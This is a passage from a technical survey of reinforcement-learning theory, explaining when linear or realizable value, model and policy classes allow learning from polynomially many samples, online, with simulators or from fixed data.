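In the construction with nearly orthogonal vectors, the gap in value between the best action and the others shrinks to order τ by the last step. Suppose instead that in every state the best action is worth at least Δ more than any action that isn't optimal. Du and colleagues showed that a learner with a generative model then needs a number of samples that is only polynomial in d, H and 1/Δ. The learner starts at the last step and estimates Q* from a few well-chosen state-action pairs, until its error is below Δ/2 everywhere. The action with the highest estimate is then optimal. One step earlier,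 it tries another set of pairs, continues with the optimal actions it already knows, and records the total reward. The expected total for each pair is exactly its Q* value, so the estimation error from the later step doesn't carry over.

Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, proved that a margin is not enough online. Their environment has one ordinary state for each action and a terminal state. The vectors v_a now have inner products of at most 1/6 in size. If the learner plays a in state b, and a is neither b nor the secret action, it moves to state a with probability

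q = ⟨v_a, v_b⟩ + ⅓,

which is between 1/6 and 1/2, and otherwise to the terminal state. This move pays −q/3. In every ordinary state b except a*'s own, the secret action pays ⟨v_b, v_a*⟩ + ⅓ and ends the episode. A learner that reaches state a can therefore still earn ⟨v_a, v_a*⟩ + ⅓, and the value of playing a in b is

−q/3 + q( ⟨v_a, v_a*⟩ + ⅓ ) = q ⟨v_a, v_a*⟩.

The cost of the move cancels the constant, which leaves a linear function with feature vector q v_a and parameter v_a*. The best action leads by at least 1/24 in every state. (Some rewards are negative, and rescaling the total to lie between 0 and 1 would shrink the margin by a factor of order H, which does not affect the conclusion.)

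An online learner gets information about a* only by playing it or by reaching the last step in an ordinary state. With H = 30, the chance of reaching that step in an ordinary state is at most one in 537 million. Wang and colleagues conclude that the learner needs a number of episodes exponential in min{d, H}. With a generative model, the learner could start at the last step. A local simulator is almost as good in this environment, because the learner can return to a state and repeat an action until the move succeeds. This takes at most six attempts per step on average, or 174 for the whole episode.

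A local simulator, which lets the learner return to visited states, also helps in general. According to *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026), an algorithm that Gen Li and colleagues published in 2021 needs only linear Q*, a margin and such a simulator. Online learning is harder because a regression is accurate only on average over the states the learner reaches, and its error may be large in rare states even when the average error is small. Wang and colleagues show that a margin is enough online if this cannot happen, for example if the features have a Gaussian distribution under every policy.

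Their lower bound again uses exponentially many actions. Weisz and colleagues expect that a modified version of their own construction would give hardness with a constant margin and few actions, but they do not prove it.

### Deterministic transitions

If both transitions and rewards are deterministic, a margin is unnecessary. Wen and Van Roy proved in 2013 that a learner in this case needs at most d suboptimal episodes, whatever the number of actions.

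Suppose the learner keeps every θ consistent with what it has established so far. Let U(x, a) be the highest value that any of these assigns to action a in state x, and suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest U. The true θ is among those kept, so U is never below Q*. If an episode is suboptimal, then U at the first step exceeded the total reward collected. Let h be the last step at which U(xₕ, aₕ) exceeded the reward collected from there to the end. At the next step, U equalled Q* for the action played, and no other action had a higher U, so the learner behaved optimally from then on. The reward collected from step h onward is therefore exactly Q*(xₕ, aₕ).

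The learner now has a linear equation for θ. It is independent of the earlier ones, because some vector satisfies all of them but not this one. After d such equations, the learner knows θ.

Noise in the rewards breaks this argument, because each equation then holds only approximately. The lower bound with nearly orthogonal vectors uses deterministic transitions, and its only randomness is in the rewards at the last step. Du and colleagues showed in 2020 that adding a margin makes the problem with deterministic transitions and noisy rewards learnable from polynomially many samples again, even online.

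Some of this carries over to nonlinear values. In *Going Beyond Linear RL*, Huang, Huang and colleagues take Q* to be a two-layer neural network with k hidden units. If the learner can query a simulator at almost any feature vector, a margin gives a sample bound polynomial in d and k. Deterministic transitions alone give a bound that is polynomial in d but exponential in k.

### Linear optimal state values

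The maximum in the Bellman equation makes the problem nonlinear. It disappears if the optimal state values V*(x) = max over a of Q*(x, a) are linear too, say V*(x) = ⟨ψ(x), w⟩ for a second known feature map ψ. Consider a candidate with parameters θ′ and w′. Its average Bellman error under a policy π is

⟨E[φ(x, a)], θ′ − θ⟩ − ⟨E[ψ(x′)], w′ − w⟩,

with expectations over the states and actions that π reaches at the given step. The policy enters only through two average feature vectors, so the matrix of these errors has rank at most 2d. As with the Bellman rank, data from a few policies therefore count against all false candidates. Du and colleagues proved in 2021 that polynomially many episodes are enough online, for any number of actions.

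This requires the learner to have the features of all states in advance, because it first has to discard every candidate for which ⟨ψ(x), w′⟩ differs from the maximum of ⟨φ(x, a), θ′⟩ at some state. If the two values are linear only on the states that the learner can reach, it cannot determine which states to check. The 2021 lower bound of Weisz and colleagues also covers that case, even with a generative model. Linear features for the whole state space therefore contain a lot of information about which states are reachable. Weisz and colleagues point out that in robotics the set of reachable states can have a complicated shape, so one is unlikely to find such features.

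### Linear values for every policy

Learning is much easier under the stronger assumption that Q^π is linear in the known features for every policy π, with a parameter vector that depends on π. A learner with a generative model can then alternate between evaluating a policy and improving it. To evaluate π, it starts from a small set of state-action pairs whose features represent all others well, follows π to the end, and regresses the total rewards on the features. The targets contain no estimates of later values, and the regression is realizable for every policy the learner evaluates. Lattimore and colleagues showed in 2020 that this approach needs only polynomially many samples and polynomial computing time. In 2022 two groups obtained the same guarantees with a local simulator.

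The question stayed open for online learning until Weisz, György and Szepesvári gave an algorithm in *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs* (2023). They start from linear MDPs, in which the mean reward and the expectation of any function of the next state are linear in φ. Every Bellman backup in a linear MDP is therefore linear, so the linear class is complete and known online algorithms work. Assuming only that Q^π is linear for every policy π does not guarantee that Bellman backups are linear.

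In a small example, action a gives reward 1 at the start and leads to a state u where every action gives reward 0. Action b gives reward 0 at the start and leads to a state w where every action gives reward 1. Both actions have value 1 at the start under every policy, so the values are linear in a single feature that equals 1 for both actions at the start, 1 in w and 0 in u. But a and b have different rewards and next states even though they share the same feature value. If the estimate for the second step is 0 everywhere, its backup assigns 1 to a and 0 to b, and no linear function of the feature can give them different values.

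In u and w, the learner's choice of action doesn't matter. If we skip these states and credit their rewards to the previous action, a and b both give a reward of 1 and end the episode, and the environment becomes linear. Weisz and colleagues prove that such states are the only obstacle to linearity. They define the range of a state as the largest difference, over all policies, that the choice of action there can make to the value. If every state has a range of at least α > 0, the environment is a linear MDP, with parameters that grow as α shrinks.

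The proof works by choosing two policies that take the better action with different probabilities in states where the choice of action matters. These probabilities can be set so that the gap between the two policies' values in each next state is proportional to any desired function of that state, within limits. One step earlier, the expected gap is the difference of two linear functions, so the expectation of the desired function is also linear.

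### Learning which states to ignore

The learner isn't given the ranges, so it has to estimate them. For each step, SkippyEleanor, the algorithm of Weisz and colleagues, keeps an ellipsoid that contains the parameter vectors of all policies, and uses it to estimate each state's range. It skips states at random, more often when the estimated range is lower, and plays a fixed action in the states it skips. In the other states, it explores optimistically with a method designed for linear MDPs.

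After each round, the algorithm checks whether the rewards along the skipped stretches agree with its predictions. If they don't, the mismatch gives new information about the parameters, so the algorithm shrinks the ellipsoid and repeats the round. It can do this only about d times per step, up to a logarithmic factor. If the rewards do agree, the policy either is nearly optimal or has visited features that earlier data did not cover, which can also happen only a limited number of times.

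The algorithm needs on the order of H¹¹d⁷/ε² interactions, up to logarithmic factors. For d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 10²⁰. The result shows that learning from polynomially many interactions does not require a simulator here, but the bound is too large to guide practice, and nobody knows how to run the algorithm efficiently.

### Samples and computation

Some linear problems can be learned from polynomially many samples but, under standard complexity assumptions, not in polynomial time. For the case where both Q* and V* are linear, Kane and colleagues proved in 2022 that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless NP = RP, that is, unless randomized algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP. This holds even with two actions, deterministic transitions and features known everywhere. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett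 and colleagues, 2023) proves a stronger lower bound for three actions. If randomized algorithms need exponential time for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with three terms per clause has a satisfying assignment, then learning takes time exponential in min{d^¼, H^¼}, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

The proof turns a formula into an environment. Each state contains a truth assignment, and the learner's actions flip variables, which at first come from clauses that are not yet satisfied. The learner gets a large reward if it finds a satisfying assignment quickly. If it runs out of time, it gets a reward of 1 with exponentially small probability and 0 otherwise. As in the lower bound with few actions, the optimal value is a low-degree polynomial in the secret assignment, so it is linear in suitable features.

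Anyone with an efficient learner could use it to solve the formula. The transitions depend only on the formula, so one can simulate them without knowing a solution. The final rewards depend on the solution, but they are so rarely nonzero that the simulation can always return 0. A learner that finds a good policy must then come across a satisfying assignment. If the rewards had no noise, Wen and Van Roy's method would solve the same problem in time of order dH.

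When every Q^π is linear, a generative model makes efficient computation possible. Karimi and Tan prove that a generative model is not enough when the values are linear only for policies in a given set Π, even if the learner only has to compete with the best policy in Π. If Π consists of the policies that are greedy for linear functions of a second set of features, finding a policy within 0.05 of the best is NP-hard. For softmax policies, which choose actions at random with probabilities that depend on such functions, they prove a lower bound on computing time that is nearly exponential in d^⅓, under the same assumption about 3-SAT. Policy iteration fails here because an improved policy need not belong to Π, and outside Π the values need not be linear.

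### Efficient online algorithms for deterministic dynamics

Online learning can also be efficient when transitions are deterministic. Frozen Policy Iteration, an algorithm by Ke and colleagues, assumes that every Q^π is linear but allows random start states and noisy rewards. A policy-iteration method stores state-action pairs with the total reward that followed, and these totals become outdated when the policy changes. With a simulator, the learner could return to the stored pairs and measure again, but online it may never see the same state twice.

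Frozen Policy Iteration doesn't need to repeat measurements. A state-action pair is covered if the stored pairs already determine its value accurately. In a state where some action isn't covered, the algorithm plays that action. Elsewhere it plays the action with the highest estimated value and keeps that choice fixed from then on. After each episode, it stores only the last pair that wasn't covered, with the total reward from there to the end of the episode. In every later state on the path, all actions were covered, so the policy there is frozen. Because the transitions are deterministic, the same pair will always lead to the same states and choices, so the stored total stays valid.

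The regret over T episodes is of order dH³√T, up to logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore falls to ε after roughly d²H⁶/ε² episodes, or 10¹⁰ for d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1. That is still a lot, but the algorithm is simple enough that Ke and colleagues also ran a version of it on standard control tasks.

*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm under a different assumption, that the linear class is Bellman complete. For each step, the algorithm builds a small set of policies whose features span those of all other policies, then uses data from these policies to plan. It can handle very large action sets if the learner can find the action that maximizes a given linear function in a given state. Unlike the linearity of Q^π, Bellman completeness can be lost when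 features are added.

### Assumptions, access and verdicts

In the table, "polynomial" means polynomial in d, H and 1/ε, and in 1/Δ where there is a margin.

| What is linear, and further assumptions | Access | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Q* | Generative model | Exponentially many samples, even with deterministic transitions and polynomially many actions |
| Q*; deterministic transitions and rewards | Online | At most d suboptimal episodes |
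| Q*; deterministic transitions, fixed number of actions | Local simulator | Polynomially many samples |
| Q*; margin | Generative model or local simulator | Polynomially many samples |
| Q*; margin | Online | Exponentially many samples, proved for exponentially many actions |
| Q*; margin and deterministic transitions | Online | Polynomially many samples |
| Q* and V* on all states, features known in advance | Online | Polynomially many samples, but no polynomial-time algorithm unless NP = RP |
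| Q* and V* on reachable states only | Generative model | Exponentially many samples once the number of actions grows with d and H |
| Q^π for every policy | Generative model or local simulator | Polynomial samples and computation |
| Q^π for every policy | Online | Polynomially many samples; efficient computation open |
| Q^π for every policy; deterministic transitions | Online | Polynomial samples and computation |
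| Q^π for the policies in a given set Π | Generative model | NP-hard for greedy policy sets |

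## When is a realizable value class enough for learning from fixed data?

A learner with fixed data cannot explore, but it does not need to if the data cover every policy. In 2019 Chen and Jiang conjectured that such data, together with a value class that contains Q*, are not enough for learning from polynomially many samples. Every guarantee known at the time also assumed Bellman completeness or something close to it. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

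### Two functions and many states

Their proof uses environments with a single real decision. They work with discounted rewards, but a version with three steps behaves in the same way. At the start, action 1 leads to a state W that pays 3/8. Action 2 leads to one of N intermediate states, but only to those in a secret subset, the planted states. A planted state leads to X with some probability and otherwise to Y. An unplanted state leads to Z with some probability and otherwise to Y. X pays 1 and Y pays nothing. After the first step, the learner's actions have no effect. The environments form two families:

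| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted states | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every intermediate state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Best first action | 1 | 2 |

Planted and unplanted states have the same value, so Q* does not depend on which states are planted. A class of two functions, f₁ for family 1 and f₂ for family 2, is therefore realizable. It also contains Q^π for every policy π, since later actions do not affect the value.

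The data cover both actions at the start, all N intermediate states evenly, and W, X and Y. They leave out Z because only unplanted states lead there, and no policy can reach them. The concentrability coefficient is 16.

The learner has to find out which family it is in. In both families, averaged over the data, 1/8 of the transitions out of the intermediate states lead to X, 3/8 to Z and 1/2 to Y. The reward in Z would distinguish the families, but it never appears in the data. The remaining clue is that any state that follows action 2 must be planted. The learner can use this only by finding the same state again among the intermediate data and seeing where it leads, which takes on the order of √N transitions.

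Foster and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least on the order of S^⅓ transitions, where S is the number of states. With their constants, a learner given 50,000 transitions still loses at least 1/32 on average in some environment of the three-step version with 10¹⁸ states. For the black-and-white screen in the first section, a learner needs more than 10⁴⁰⁹ transitions.

The learner would do better with less data if the intermediate data came only from planted states, because the share that leads to X would then reveal the family. Instead, the data include states that don't matter, and the learner can't tell them from those that do. Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage. An online learner avoids it by taking action 2 in 100 episodes and comparing the average reward with 3/8. The average falls on the wrong side with probability below 5%.

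The example also shows how much larger a class may have to be to satisfy completeness. In family 1, the backup of f₂ is 1/4 on planted states and 3/4 on unplanted ones, so a complete class needs a different function for every possible planted set. With 1,000 intermediate states, that is more than 10²⁹⁹ functions. A model class would have to be just as large, so knowing the family of environments doesn't help the learner here.

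The proof relies on random transitions. If transitions are deterministic, the squared temporal-difference error has no variance term from the next state, so minimizing it succeeds under the same coverage and realizability assumptions.

### Linear features

If we use f₁ and f₂ as features, the example becomes a linear problem with d = 2. Earlier lower bounds for linear Q* and fixed data assumed only that the data vary in every direction of feature space, which is weaker than concentrability. Such data can miss important states. Suppose state s gives no reward and leads to state t, which gives an unknown reward, and both have the same feature. Data from s alone cover the only direction in feature space but never include the reward in t. In 2020, Amortila, Jiang and Xie published a two-state example in which infinitely many data are also not enough. Foster and colleagues' result is stronger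 because it holds with good coverage of the states themselves, two features and a short horizon.

### Data from an actual policy

Nobody could collect the data in this example by acting in the environment, because at least half of the intermediate states are unreachable. Foster and colleagues therefore prove a second lower bound for data collected by a mixture of policies.

The construction stacks several layers of intermediate states. The unplanted states of one layer lead to the planted states of the next, and only the last layer leads to Z. Action 2 selects a layer at random, with a probability that halves from each layer to the next. Every state is now reachable, but with L layers the chance of reaching Z is of order 2⁻ᴸ, so the data can still leave Z out almost entirely. The data also contain far more unplanted states than a typical episode does, which again hides the transition probabilities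 of the planted ones.

This lower bound is of order

min{ S^⅓ / (log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)) },

where C is the bound on the concentrability coefficient. It is weaker than the first one, since the learner can now escape if C or the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is small. The middle term reaches a billion only when C is about 960. But a sample size polynomial in C, the horizon and log|𝓠| is still impossible in general.

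### A tournament between candidates

Shortly before this proof, Xie and Jiang showed that realizability is enough if the data satisfy pushforward concentrability, which requires the data to cover the next states of every state and action. Their algorithm, BVFT (Batch Value-Function Tournament), compares candidate value functions in pairs.

To test f against f′, BVFT rounds the values of both functions to a grid and groups state-action pairs that have the same rounded values under both functions. If values lie between 0 and 1 and the grid has ten values, there are at most 100 groups. In each group, BVFT averages the targets r + max over a′ of f(x′, a′). The score of f against f′ is the root mean square difference between f and these averages. BVFT returns the greedy policy of the candidate f whose largest score against any f′ is smallest.

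The averages are the Bellman backup of f in a merged environment, where all members of a group share the same average reward and next-state distribution. If Q* is one of the two functions, all members of a group have the same Q* up to rounding, so Q* is also the only solution of the merged environment's Bellman equation. A wrong candidate therefore gets a bad score when compared with Q*, while Q* gets a good score in every comparison. Comparing two wrong candidates may give a meaningless result, but this doesn't affect the scores of Q*.

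Grouping by all candidates at once would be simpler, but with a grid of ten values it could produce 10^|𝓠| groups, far too many to estimate the average in each.

The two-function example shows why BVFT needs the stronger coverage. In a match between f₁ and f₂, all intermediate states belong to one group. The average target of f₁ there is

1/8 × 1 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/4,

which is what f₁ predicts. For f₂ it is

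1/8 × 1 + 3/8 × 1 = 1/2,

which is what f₂ predicts. Both get a perfect score in both families. The merged environment leads from action 2 to Z with probability 3/8, although no policy can get there in the true one, and the candidates' disagreement about Z goes untested. Pushforward concentrability rules this out. Its bound applies to each state and action separately, and an average over a group can't exceed the largest of its members. Any merged environment therefore satisfies the same bound. Ordinary concentrability does not carry over in this way.

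For discounted rewards, the guarantee is of order

C² ln(|𝓠|/δ) / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸)

transitions for a loss of ε times the highest possible value, up to logarithmic factors. Here C is the pushforward coefficient times a factor for how evenly the data cover the actions. One factor of 1/ε² comes from the number of groups and the other from the usual statistical error. For C = 20, a million candidates, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and an effective horizon of 10, the expression is about 7 × 10¹⁵.

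BVFT also has to compare every pair of candidates, which is infeasible for a large class but easy for a small one. Xie and Jiang suggest using it for model selection. A practitioner who has trained 20 networks with different algorithms and settings can choose among them with 380 comparisons on held-out data, but the guarantee requires at least one of the networks to be close to Q*. Supervised learning uses cross-validation for this purpose, but reinforcement learning had no comparable method with a good guarantee before BVFT.

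### Do whole trajectories help?

In both lower bounds of Foster and colleagues, the learner receives separate transitions. Real datasets usually consist of whole episodes, which show where each action eventually leads. In the two-function example, episodes from a policy that sometimes plays action 2 would directly reveal that action's value.

Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in another paper titled *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that data made up of whole episodes is not enough in general. They study policy evaluation, in which the learner estimates the value of a given policy π using a class that contains Q^π. They show that a measure of coverage, the aggregated concentrability coefficient, gives both upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed in the worst case. To define it, they merge states, as BVFT does, in this case those that no function in the class distinguishes.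 They then compare the policy's occupancy in the merged environment with the data. The coefficient is never larger than the pushforward coefficient, which explains why BVFT works. In the two-function example, it is infinite because of Z.

Jia and colleagues then construct two-action environments in which the data at every step come from one policy. The ordinary concentrability coefficient is of order H³, but the aggregated coefficient is exponential in H.

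Finally, they convert problems that are hard when the data are separate transitions into problems that are hard when the data are whole episodes. Liu and colleagues describe the idea as adding steps at which the data-collecting policy often takes an action that leads to a random state. What happens after this action gives no information about what came before, so the learner gets little more from an episode than from a set of separate transitions. The policy under evaluation never takes this action.

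If Q^π is linear in known features for every policy π, not just the one under evaluation, a near-optimal policy can be found from a number of trajectories that is polynomial in d, H and the concentrability coefficient, and proportional to 1/ε². Tkachuk and Weisz (2024) prove this in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*. No such guarantee is possible when the data consists of separate transitions, as the two-feature example shows.

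The method builds on the idea from the previous section that such an environment becomes linear if the learner skips states where its choice of action hardly matters. To skip a stretch of an episode, the learner needs to know how much reward the stretch produced and where it ended. A trajectory contains both, but separate transitions cannot be joined into a stretch. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) extends the positive result to policy evaluation.

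### Classes that are partly complete

Completeness need not hold exactly. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Zanette, 2022) measures how far a class is from complete. For each f in the class, it divides the distance from T f to the nearest function in the class by the distance from T f to f, using root-mean-square distances over the data. The largest of these ratios is the incompleteness factor β. It is 0 for a complete class and never exceeds 1, because f itself belongs to the class.

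The corrected squared loss from the second section is the square of the second distance minus the square of the first. It is therefore at least 1 − β² times the squared Bellman error of f. If β is less than 1, a function with a nonzero Bellman error on the data can't have a loss of zero. Zanette proves that, for policy evaluation with discounted rewards, the error of the function with the lowest loss is at most of order

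1/(1 − γ) × 1/(1 − β) × √( C ln(|𝓠|/δ) / n ),

where C compares Bellman errors under the policy with those under the data. For β = 0.7 the error is 3.3 times as large as for a complete class, so the learner needs 11 times as much data. Earlier analyses of the same method included an error that no amount of data could remove. Zanette notes that the argument also works for optimization.

In the two-function example, β is 1. In family 2, the backup of f₁ is 1/2 on planted states and 1/6 on unplanted ones. Its average over the data is 1/4, the value f₁ assigns, so no function that is constant on the intermediate states comes closer to the backup than f₁ does. The algorithm does not need to know β, but β depends on the unknown transitions, so the learner can't tell from its class alone whether the bound is useful.

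### Density ratios

All the results so far assume that the data cover every policy, or the one under evaluation. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022) look for a near-optimal policy when the data cover only one good policy, and they don't assume completeness either. Instead, they give the learner a second class 𝓦 that contains the ratio w(x, a) = d(x, a)/μ(x, a) between that policy's occupancy d and the data distribution μ. GLOW uses similar classes online.

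Their algorithm, PRO-RL, searches for an occupancy. The numbers d(x, a) describe a possible policy only if the probability of being in each state equals the probability of entering it. A function v from a class 𝓥 sets a price for violating this condition in each state. With a fixed horizon and a quadratic penalty, the objective is

E[v(x₁)] + sum over steps of E_μ[ w(x, a)( r + v(x′) − v(x) ) − (α/2) w(x, a)² ].

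The learner chooses the w that maximizes the minimum of this quantity over v. As in GLOW, the temporal-difference error is not squared, which avoids double-sampling bias. To get a policy, the learner multiplies w by the action probabilities of the policy that collected the data.

The penalty with weight α keeps the learner close to the data. Suppose one action leads from the start to a state b with reward 1, and the other leads to a state c, where one action gives reward 1 and the other gives 0. The data include both first actions but nothing from c. Both first actions are optimal, but only the one that leads to b is safe, because the learner can't tell from the data which action is better in c. Zhan and colleagues show that without the penalty, the algorithm may choose the action that leads to c even with unlimited data, because b and c have the same optimal value. With the penalty, the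 solution has to stay where there are data, and c has a lower value than b in the penalized problem.

The guarantee requires 𝓥 and 𝓦 to contain the value function and the ratio that solve this penalized problem. PRO-RL then needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to compete with the penalized optimum. Competing with the true optimum takes on the order of 1/ε⁶, because α has to shrink with ε, and the basic theorem then requires the data to cover both the penalized and the true optimal policies. Zhan and colleagues remove this requirement by capping the ratios, so that the learner competes with the best policy that the data cover up to the cap.

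Assuming that 𝓦 is realizable can be very strong. In the two-function example, the ratio for a policy that plays action 2 is zero on every unplanted state, so 𝓦 must contain a different member for every possible planted set, as a complete value class must.

### A complete class and one covered policy

Completeness is enough when the data cover all policies. If the class also contains Q^π for every policy, completeness is enough even when the data cover only one policy. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues resolved an open question by proving that completeness and Q*-realizability are not enough when the data cover only an optimal policy.

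At the start of their environment, the learner chooses between actions u and v. One of them pays 1 with probability ½ + Δ and leads to a random member of a safe group of m states. The other pays 1 with probability ½ and leads to a random member of a risky group of the same size. The learner doesn't know which action is which, or how the 2m states divide into the two groups. Each group leads to its own final state, where the learner chooses between x, y and z:

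| | Better of x and y | Worse of x and y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe final state | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Risky final state | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The better of x and y is the same in both final states, but the data contain only z there, so they don't show which one it is. The data contain u and v equally often. An optimal policy plays the better of u and v and then z, so its coverage coefficient is 2.

Both final states have an optimal value of 1, and so do all 2m states in the middle, however they divide into groups. Q* therefore depends only on which of u and v gives the higher reward and which of x and y gives a reward of −2. This gives two possible functions for the first step, one for the middle and two for the end, so four functions are enough. The class is also complete, because the backup of either final function is 1 on all middle states, and the backup of the middle function is one of the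 two functions for the first step.

The learner should avoid x and y. In the risky final state, each of them pays 1 or −2 with equal probability as far as the learner knows, which is −½ on average and worse than z. But if it always plays z, it gets 1 in the safe final state and nothing in the risky one. It must therefore find out whether u or v leads to the safe group, and there are two ways to do so:

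- It can compare the rewards of u and v, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples.
- It can look for a middle state that appears once after u or v and once before a final state, which takes on the order of √m samples.

With n transitions from each step, Liu and colleagues show that any learner loses at least

½ (1 − 6n²/m − 4√n Δ)

on average, provided m is at least 4n². For n = 100,000, m = 10¹² and Δ = 0.0001, this is 0.41. (Total rewards here range from −2 to 2, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the loss is about 0.10.) To bring in ε, they let the episode enter this environment only with probability 4ε and otherwise pay nothing. Most of the data are then useless, and the learner needs at least on the order of

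(1/ε) × min{ √S, 1/Δ² }

samples. Since S can be arbitrarily large and Δ arbitrarily small, no polynomial bound in the usual quantities is possible.

Unusually, the problem gets harder without limit as the gap shrinks. Normally, a learner that can't tell apart two actions whose values differ by Δ loses at most Δ by choosing the wrong one. Here the Q* values of u and v are almost equal because an optimal player would earn 1 in either final state. A learner that has seen only z can earn 1 in only one of them, so it loses 1 + Δ if it chooses the wrong action.

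Whole episodes would solve the original problem, because they show which final state follows u. Liu and colleagues therefore repeat the middle layer about H times and apply the method of Jia and colleagues. In the repeated layers, one action keeps the learner in its group, and the other costs 2 and moves it to a random state of either group. The policy that collected the data chooses both actions equally often. With H = 30, it avoids the random move throughout only about one in 67 million episodes. The lower bound for trajectories is of order min{2ᴴ, √S, 1/Δ²}/ε, divided by a polynomial in H.

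### Estimation and decision

In this construction, the learner lacks a policy that is good in every environment compatible with the four functions. Estimating Q* is not the difficulty, since all four satisfy the Bellman equation along the optimal policy's path up to an error of Δ, even before the learner has seen any data. Liu and colleagues derive a general bound from this observation.

Let 𝓠_conf be the set of functions that remain plausible after the learner has seen the data, and 𝓜_conf the set of all models whose optimal value function lies in 𝓠_conf. Let D^π(f, M) be the squared average Bellman error of f in model M along the path of π. The decision complexity is

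min over ρ, max over M in 𝓜_conf, of E[ J_M(π_M) − J_M(π) ] − γ × (max over f in 𝓠_conf of D^{π_M}(f, M)),

where ρ, π_M and γ (a weight here, not a discount factor) mean the same as in the decision-estimation coefficient of the third section. If 𝓠_conf contains Q*, a learner that plays the minimizing ρ loses at most

decision complexity + γ × (max over f in 𝓠_conf of D^{π*}(f, M*)).

The second term is the estimation error, which is small if the data cover π* and the learner can rule out functions with large Bellman errors there. This coefficient measures errors along the path of π_M, rather than the path of the learner's own policy as the earlier coefficient does, because the learner can't collect data with its policy.

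A small example shows the benefit of minimizing over ρ. Suppose one state has two plausible functions. One gives actions x, y and z the values 1, 0 and 0.99, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 0.99. A common form of pessimism picks the function with the lowest optimal value and plays its best action. Both optimal values are 1 here, so this method plays x or y and loses 1 if the other function is correct. The minimizing ρ plays z and loses 0.01 in either case.

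Each part of the bound can be controlled separately. For the decision complexity, Liu and colleagues give three sufficient conditions:

- The best action beats all others by at least Δ in every state.
- Actions are continuous and Q* is linear in their features, with a loss that grows fast enough as the learner moves away from the best action.
- The objective includes a suitable penalty for deviating from a reference policy.

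Any one of three conditions is enough to control the estimation error: the value class is complete, a class 𝓦 contains the density ratio of the optimal policy, or the Bellman rank is low and the data meet two requirements. Each sample must contain two independent transitions from the same randomly chosen policy, and these policies must cover the optimal one in the features that define the rank.

Learning is possible when any condition from the first group is combined with any from the second, which gives nine settings, seven of them new. For example, with a complete class and a gap of Δ, the number of samples is proportional to 1/(Δ²ε²) and polynomial in H and the coverage coefficient. The lower bound shows that the factor 1/Δ² is unavoidable when the number of states is very large. With a complete class and a penalized objective, the analysis also gives Conservative Q-Learning, a widely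 used algorithm for fixed data, its first guarantee with general function classes.

Linear classes are an exception to the negative result. Golowich and Moitra proved in 2024 that a complete linear class is enough, without a gap or penalty, when the data cover only an optimal policy.

### Assumptions and verdicts

In the table, "yes" means that polynomially many samples are enough.

| What the class contains | Further assumption | What the data cover | Form of data | Verdict |
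|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q^π for every policy | None | All policies | Transitions | No |
| Q* | Deterministic transitions | All policies | Transitions | Yes |
| Q* | None | Next states of every state and action | Transitions | Yes |
| Q* | Completeness | All policies | Transitions | Yes |
| Q^π for the policy under evaluation | β below 1 | That policy | Transitions | Yes, with a factor of 1/(1 − β)² |
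| Q^π for the policy under evaluation | None | That policy | Trajectories | No |
| Q^π for every policy | Linear in known features | All policies | Trajectories | Yes |
| Value function of the penalized problem | A second class contains its density ratio | One good policy, with capped ratios | Transitions | Yes |
| Q^π for every policy | Completeness | One good policy | Transitions | Yes |
| Q* | Completeness | An optimal policy | Transitions or trajectories | No |
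| Q* | Completeness and a gap of Δ | An optimal policy | Transitions | Yes, with a factor of 1/Δ² |
| Q* | Completeness and a linear class | An optimal policy | Transitions | Yes |

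## Is a realizable policy class enough?

A policy, unlike a model or a value function, makes no predictions that the learner can test. The learner can judge a policy only by the rewards of episodes in which the learner acted as that policy would have. Policy realizability is easier to satisfy than model or value realizability, because a simple rule may pick the best action even when values and dynamics are complicated. But it is not enough on its own for learning from polynomially many samples, even with low coverability and a generative model. A good reset distribution only partly helps.

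### Spanning capacity

Jia and colleagues measure a policy class Π by its spanning capacity 𝔠. At each step of an environment with deterministic transitions, the policies in Π together reach some number of state-action pairs. The spanning capacity is the largest such number over all steps and all deterministic environments with the same states, actions and horizon. It also equals the highest coverability Π can have in any environment, deterministic or random.

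For the class of all fixed length-H sequences with two possible actions per step, 𝔠 is 2ᴴ, the number of leaves in the full tree. But 𝔠 can also be small for a very large class. Suppose each policy plays action 1 in a single state and action 0 everywhere else. In a deterministic environment, always playing 0 follows one path, and each policy in the class can leave this path at most once. The class therefore reaches at most H + 1 state-action pairs at any step, however many states there are.

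With a generative model, 𝔠 determines the worst-case sample complexity almost exactly, whether or not Π is realizable. Any learner needs on the order of 𝔠/ε² samples in some environment, because one can hide a reward at any of the 𝔠 pairs. To get close to this number, the learner draws a start state and requests one next state for each action that some policy in Π would take there. It continues in the same way to the last step. The result is a small deterministic environment with at most H𝔠 pairs, in which each policy follows one path and earns its true value on average. About ln|Π|/ε² such trees are enough to compare all policies, which takes on the order of

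H 𝔠 ln(|Π|/δ) / ε²

samples in total. With H = 30 and a million states per step, the class in the last example has 30 million policies but a capacity of 31. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression is about 1.9 million, while testing each policy separately would take about three billion episodes. A local simulator is enough for this method, since the learner only continues from states it has already seen.

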